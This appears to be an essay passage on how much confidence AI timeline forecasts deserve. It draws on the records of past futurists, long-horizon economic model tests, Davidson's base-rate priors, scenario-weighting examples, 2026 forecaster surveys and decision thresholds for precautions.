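In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive and Clarke's fairly solid, but thought Heinlein's was bad because only one of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear outcome was right. He concluded that the three had done about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who were not trying very hard.

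All three were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect people. Together, they were right in 51% of their predictions about capabilities and 35% of those about effects on people. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old technology predictions, gives a similar impression. It rates futurists as much better than their contemporaries at judging what would become feasible, but often too optimistic about timing and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

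Arb's scoring has several weaknesses. Getting half right is a good result only if the predictions were hard, and the people who rated difficulty for Arb already knew what had happened. Arb also left out the ambiguous cases, which raises the hit rates. If those cases count as misses, the rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can predict when a technology will arrive, which is the purpose of an AI timeline.

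The scores also depend on interpretation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it thought he meant travel for ordinary people, but one reader took him to mean any space travel, in which case he was right. Heinlein also predicted that a central electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right, then changed it to ambiguous after the same reader complained.

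For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage had a language model repeat the exercise on one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so even this modest agreement is probably an overestimate.

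Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than these earlier ones, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and practised stating probabilities. This is plausible, but it depends on what they spent that time on. The largest error in Cotra's report came from the input she had researched least, and the elaborate models of solar costs did worse than simple extrapolation.

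He makes a better point about confidence, which is that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they sounded sure of them. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, proved accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, called the two men grossly overconfident because he took them to be 90 to 95% sure of each forecast. At 90%, their average Brier score would be (0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45. If they had put 45% on every forecast, their score would have improved to about 0.25 with the same ideas about the future.

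### Economic forecasts over 10, 25 and 50 years

Statistical models quantify their own uncertainty, which makes it easier to test them for overconfidence. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple models on ten economic variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates. Data for each variable came from 7 to 18 countries, giving 136 series of roughly 150 years each. Starting with 48 years of data, they had each model forecast a variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast included a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time.

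The table shows how often it did. For variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth, the table uses a model in which each year's value moves part of the way back to that average. For variables that can drift for decades, such as interest rates, it uses a random walk, in which the best forecast is the latest value. The brackets contain the middle half of the results.

| Years ahead | Growth, inflation and similar variables | Interest rates and similar variables |
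|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61 to 80%) | 70% (58 to 77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53 to 78%) | 72% (39 to 84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28 to 80%) | 78% (44 to 89%) |

Lunsford and West judged these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but found none that was at 50 years. The typical results for interest rates look acceptable even at 50 years, but they vary too much between countries and variables for anyone to rely on the stated range in a particular case. This gives some support to the ratio of forecast length to data length as a distinguishing feature, because the models had about 50 years of data and their stated ranges were reasonably reliable 25 years ahead but not 50.

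Choosing the wrong model did more harm than forecasting further ahead. One model treated each year's value as an independent draw around a fixed average. Its 68% ranges for interest rates and similar variables typically contained the ten-year outcome only 13% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong about how a quantity behaves can therefore be badly overconfident even over a short period.

Although the test uses 136 series, its independent data are limited. Each series contains at most ten separate ten-year periods, four 25-year periods and two fifty-year periods, and most of the countries went through the same wars and booms. The 150 years covered also contain no lasting acceleration as large as the one some AI forecasters expect. The results support giving honest ranges for ordinary economic variables a generation ahead, but they cannot show that such ranges would hold during an acceleration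 that large.

### Benchmarks, automated research and society

Forecasts of transformative AI usually combine claims about test scores, AI research and society. These claims have such different features that a single verdict on the whole forecast would be misleading.

| Feature | AI completes ever longer test tasks | AI takes over AI research | AI transforms society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity and date? | Yes | Partly | Seldom |
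| Mechanism tested independently? | Yes, on many models | Partly, mostly on private data | No |
| Said what would end the trend? | Partly | Limits named but not measured | Partly |
| Forecast span ÷ data span | About 0.1 for one year ahead, 0.7 for five | About 1 | No comparable data |
| Independent past cases | Dozens of models | None | Two at most |
| Record so far | Errors in both directions | One large surprise | Too early to score |

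The benchmark claim most resembles the forecasts that held. Like Moore's forecast, it extrapolates a measured quantity whose causes forecasters can track, in this case computing power, better algorithms and investment. *AI 2027* predicted higher scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved, while Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low. Neither error was large by the standards of longer-range technology forecasts. The main risk is applying the claim to tasks without checkable answers, or to tasks so long that the measure is no longer meaningful.

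The claim about research shares some features with the proliferation forecasts. Specialists are following a programme with visible steps and know some of the obstacles, such as the supply of computing power for experiments. But several states had built nuclear weapons before 1988, whereas nobody has yet automated a whole field of research. The evidence of acceleration covers about a year, comes mostly from one company, and is largely secret. The AI Futures Project's own model had made the recent speed-up look very unlikely, which suggests that the project understood the process less well than its probabilities implied. There is also a risk of repeating Rowen's mistake, because good evidence that AI can carry out well-specified research tasks does not show that it can decide which research to do.

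The claim about society resembles the forecasts that did worst. Its outcome depends on what employers, governments and voters choose, and the science fiction writers, Kurzweil and Rowen all did badly on such questions. Some versions of the claim are easy to check, such as explosive growth in Davidson's sense, but "all white-collar work" could mean every task, every job or only what machines could do if employers let them. The precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which few people, if any, foresaw. None of this favours the opposite forecast, that society will barely change, because that forecast depends on the same choices and no one has tested a mechanism for it either.

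Opposing camps can test their long-range forecasts before the final dates arrive. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that they choose questions together and agree beforehand how far each possible answer should change their minds. People who expect AI to transform the economy by the early 2030s and people who don't could each forecast output per hour and office employment for 2027 and 2028. Yearly changes in these figures might resolve the dispute early, as the population growth rate did for von Foerster's curve.

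## How confident an AI timeline can be

Until the results of such tests are in, forecasters have to turn mixed evidence into probabilities. They can start with a prior, the probability they would give before looking at AI progress.

### A base rate for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learned only how much effort people had put into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asked what probability she should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

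The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for a similar problem, in which a person knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. Suppose AI researchers have the same unknown chance p of success each year, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

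with both integrals running from 0 to 1. By the end of 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the next sixteen years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Decades of failure have lowered the estimate, but it started far too high. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting one try a month instead of one a year raises the chance of success in the first ten years to 99%.

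He therefore set the first-year chance at 1/N, where N can be much larger than Laplace's 2. After n failures the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Davidson chose N by looking at how often people succeed at comparable things. But AGI belongs to many reference classes, which lead to different values of N.

| Reference class | What Davidson took from it | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
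|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | 1/50 if one is optimistic, 1/300 if one allows for failures missing from the list | 12% or 4% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures falls each year | 1/170 | 6% |

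No calculation can determine which class is right. Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He settled on roughly 1/300 and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

A calendar year is also a poor unit when effort is growing quickly. When Davidson counted work by researchers instead of years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted computing power, it rose to 15%. The estimates rose because a large share of all the effort ever made would fall between 2020 and 2036. He combined the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

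The common objection that people have tried and failed to build AGI for decades should barely change the forecast of someone who expected the project to take centuries. If she gave it a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, 64 years of failure lower her estimate for the next year only to 1/364.

*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains Davidson's model. One commenter on it called the model "useless" because AGI research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson had already tested a more realistic model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of success started much lower than the simple model's, but was within a factor of two of it after a few decades, because an outsider cannot tell how many steps remain.

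That answers the objection about trials, but not the more basic objection that the model leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson acknowledged this omission and in 2021 thought it made the model's near-term probabilities too high. It probably makes them too low now that AI systems can finish programming tasks that take a person a week.

### Who bears the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that can automate scientific research at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He used Davidson's result to answer people who find such forecasts too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. He argued that this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. For example, one can doubt a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google because there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none became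 Google. He then examined several such comparisons for AI and concluded that none imposes an enormous burden of proof.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to move from one probability to another. The odds of a claim after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Davidson's central estimate for 2060 was about 13%, or odds of 13 to 87. Raising that to Karnofsky's 50% takes evidence that is 87/13, or about 7, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Going from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes a factor of 8. Evidence of this strength is not extraordinary. A positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people supplies a factor of 9.

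A sceptic can argue that the starting probability is too high. Davidson's low-end inputs give a 5% chance of AGI by 2100, and raising that to two-thirds requires multiplying the odds by 38. A sceptic can also start from economic growth, which has been fairly steady in the leading economies for well over a century. Karnofsky called this a reasonable perspective and said it made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036.

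Her best answer is that Davidson's prior covers only a capability, whereas Karnofsky was defending a much larger claim, that this century has a 15 to 30% chance of being the most important in history. For that to be true, AI or digital people would have to displace humans as the main force in world events, and then be able to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Karnofsky gave each of these steps at least a 50% chance if the one before it happens. He put a typical century's chance of being the most important in this way at about 1 in 1,000, so his estimate for this century was more than a hundred times higher. The record of AI research cannot justify that increase, because it contains no evidence about either step.

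Confident sceptics also need strong evidence. Someone who starts from Davidson's odds of 4 to 1 against AGI this century needs evidence that multiplies those odds by about 25 to become 99% sure that nobody will build it, which is 99 to 1 against. That factor is about three times the one Karnofsky needed for his own forecast about 2100.

### Mixing three models

A forecaster can learn little about the shape of a timeline from a prior of this kind. To estimate the shape, she can describe several ways the future might go, estimate a date under each, and weight each scenario by how likely she thinks it is. The example below uses invented numbers for a forecast, made at the end of 2026, of when AI will transform the economy.

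- In the trend model, AI keeps improving at its recent pace and people put it to use quickly.
- In the slowdown model, progress falters because money, chips or ideas run short, or because governments restrain it.
- In the lag model, AI improves as fast as in the trend model, but companies, laws and construction take years to catch up.

The last column weights the trend and slowdown models at 30% each and the lag model at 40%. The combined probability by 2035, for example, is 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 35%.

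| By the end of | Trend | Slowdown | Lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| 2050 | 95% | 40% | 75% | 71% |
| 2070 | 97% | 60% | 90% | 83% |
| 2100 | 98% | 75% | 95% | 90% |

If the probability rises evenly between the rows, the combined forecast reaches 10% in about 2029, 50% in about 2040 and 90% in about 2100. This range is much wider than the trend model's, which runs from 2027 to 2040. A forecaster who trusted only that model would seem far more precise only because she had ignored the ways it could be wrong.

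The next table changes the weights.

| Weights: trend, slowdown, lag | Chance by 2030 | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 17% | 2029 | 2040 | 2100 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 31% | 2028 | 2034 | 2082 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 7% | 2031 | 2047 | After 2100 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 8% | 2031 | 2042 | 2094 |

The median moves by thirteen years but the 10% point by only three. The early end of the range depends almost entirely on the trend model, and giving that model even 10% weight keeps an early date credible. The late end depends mostly on the slowdown model. Two forecasters can therefore disagree strongly about the median while agreeing that 2031 is possible and that 2070 might be too early.

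### How far one surprise should move the weights

If a forecaster's favourite model gave an event a 4% chance, a rival model gave it 20%, and the event happened, the odds in favour of the rival should rise fivefold. The AI Futures Project was in a similar position in November 2026, because its model had given a low probability to the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic. However, no published rival had given that speed-up 20%.

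The effect depends on how much the forecaster trusted her model beforehand and on how reliable the report is. The last column assumes that observers would report the event 90% of the time if it happened and 10% if it did not. The report then has a probability of 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13% under the favourite model and 26% under the rival, so the odds in favour of the rival only double.

| Weight on the favourite model before | After, if the event certainly happened | After, if the report may be wrong |
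|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 91% |
| 80% | 44% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% | 34% |

Someone who was 80% sure of her model should therefore still give it substantial weight after one surprise, especially an uncertain one. The rival model's 20% must also have been stated in advance, since anyone can build a model afterwards that makes a known event look likely.

The effect of a surprise also depends on which models it favors. Both the trend model and the lag model predict faster AI research, so suppose it had a 20% probability under each of them and 4% under the slowdown model. Bayes' rule then changes the trend model's weight from 30% to 39%, the slowdown model's from 30% to 8%, and the lag model's from 40% to 53%. The 90% point moves from about 2100 to 2069, but the median moves only from 2040 to 2037, because faster AI research makes very late dates less likely without showing how quickly society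 will change. If the surprise had instead been a jump in productivity across the economy, which had a 20% probability only under the trend model, the median would have moved to about 2033.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has a certain ability, until it has some effect on the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

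Lifland and colleagues are at the early end, with a November forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. Mowshowitz thinks they are moving in the right direction but puts the chance of reaching their milestone in 2027 slightly below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had slowed development. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, and Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global risks, both give central estimates around 2030 for AI with broader abilities.

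The forecast at the late end comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the panel's AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for the year in which most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

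In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But Sarma and colleagues report that respondents to the same survey put the full automation of labour in 2116. It is hard to see why people would stay in work for another 69 years after AI could do every task better or more cheaply, so much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked.

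In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI replaces a company's researchers | Probably 2027 | None given here, and conditional on no deliberate slowdown |
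| Metaculus, July | First general AI system, by the site's own criteria | Late 2030 | Middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2031 | Individual medians from 2028 to 2050 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% range from about 2029 to 2126 |
| Superforecasters, April to May | AGI as the panel defined it | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance that it comes before 2100 |
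| AI experts, April to May | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065, with an 80% chance that it comes before 2100 |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so newspapers can easily misreport them. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if that probability rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065. These figures are rough, since they combine the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.

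The panel has probably been too cautious about the near term. In the same survey, its median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better, and heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on next year's test scores, but a much weaker reason to trust company heads about the economy, because forecasting eighteen months of technical progress well doesn't show that they can judge how society will respond.

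The forecasters with the earliest dates have also changed them often. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". In November, METR's estimate surprised them.

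A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each. If she knows her median often moves by a year or more within a few months, her distribution has to be wide enough to allow for that.

Ord argues that when informed people persistently disagree, forecasters should use a broad probability distribution. He points out that even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 had an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2030, for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task. Ord contrasts such forecasts with the statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

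Ord's 80% range for transformative AI spans almost a century. That breadth is reasonable, but a forecaster who gave a similarly broad range for next year's task lengths would be ignoring good data. Forecasters can also use a broad range so that they are never wrong. Ord avoids this by also giving transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which can be scored alongside other forecasts.

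### Institutions and the pace of change

On the day that Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which gives reasons to put more weight on something like the lag model. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. In drug development, for example, AI may find promising compounds much faster, but clinical trials take years. They say many people either dismiss this obstacle or treat it as permanent, when they should ask whether trials can safely be made faster.

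Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The history of electricity supports their view well. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working to get the full benefit.

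Economists and other forecasters seem to expect something similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of about 4%, below the 30% that Davidson called explosive.

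Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that research itself is close to full automation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result agrees with METR's finding that models still judge research poorly. But the evidence is about the agents of 2026 and gives little idea of how long the gap will last.

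The argument about institutions is much stronger for some effects than for others. An AI company does not need anyone's approval to use its own models in its own research, so slow institutions elsewhere do not make a superhuman researcher in 2027 less likely. Criminals who use AI to break into computers do not wait for organisations to adapt either. Institutions can also move fast in an emergency, as when regulators authorised Covid vaccines within a year of the virus being identified. Kapoor and colleagues give no dates, so a forecaster cannot use their argument to decide whether to expect a lag of five years or forty. But it is a good reason to use a later and wider distribution for changes in the economy than for changes in AI.

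### Which decisions need a date

A wide distribution is still enough for many decisions. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L if transformative AI arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the probability of arrival by then is greater than c/L. In the invented example, that probability ranged from 7% to 31% depending on the weights. If the loss is fifty times the cost, the threshold is 2%, so the precaution is worth taking under every set of weights. If the loss is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%, so it is not worth taking under any of them. The choice depends on the weights only when the threshold falls within the 7% to 31% range, as it does when the loss is eight times the cost and the threshold is 12.5%.

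Sarma and colleagues list policies they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050: expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with policies whose value depends on when it arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if transformative AI is coming soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if there will be time to react.

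Some people argue that governments should plan for early dates because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument can defend almost any spending, and that the harms of premature regulation, such as research that nobody pursues, are easy to overlook. People who leave out these harms underestimate c in the threshold.

Individuals face the same choice. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book about the risks of AI, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks this was a mistake, since he sees about a four in five chance that transformative AI will take longer than that. Founding an organisation or training students is also useful mainly if AI takes longer. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late,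 while work aimed at late dates is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. That seems right for testing AI systems, but not for a campaign that stakes its credibility on AI arriving in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks a good plan must hold up whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later.

Other decisions do need a narrow date. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres must earn enough before its loans fall due, and a student may have to choose between a job now and a six-year degree. Present evidence does not support a reliable prediction of the year in which AI will transform the economy. Where possible, the company and the student can divide their commitments into stages and decide beforehand what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest signals of this kind for governments, including AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and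 the automation of more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues at its recent pace, the first could arrive in 2027.
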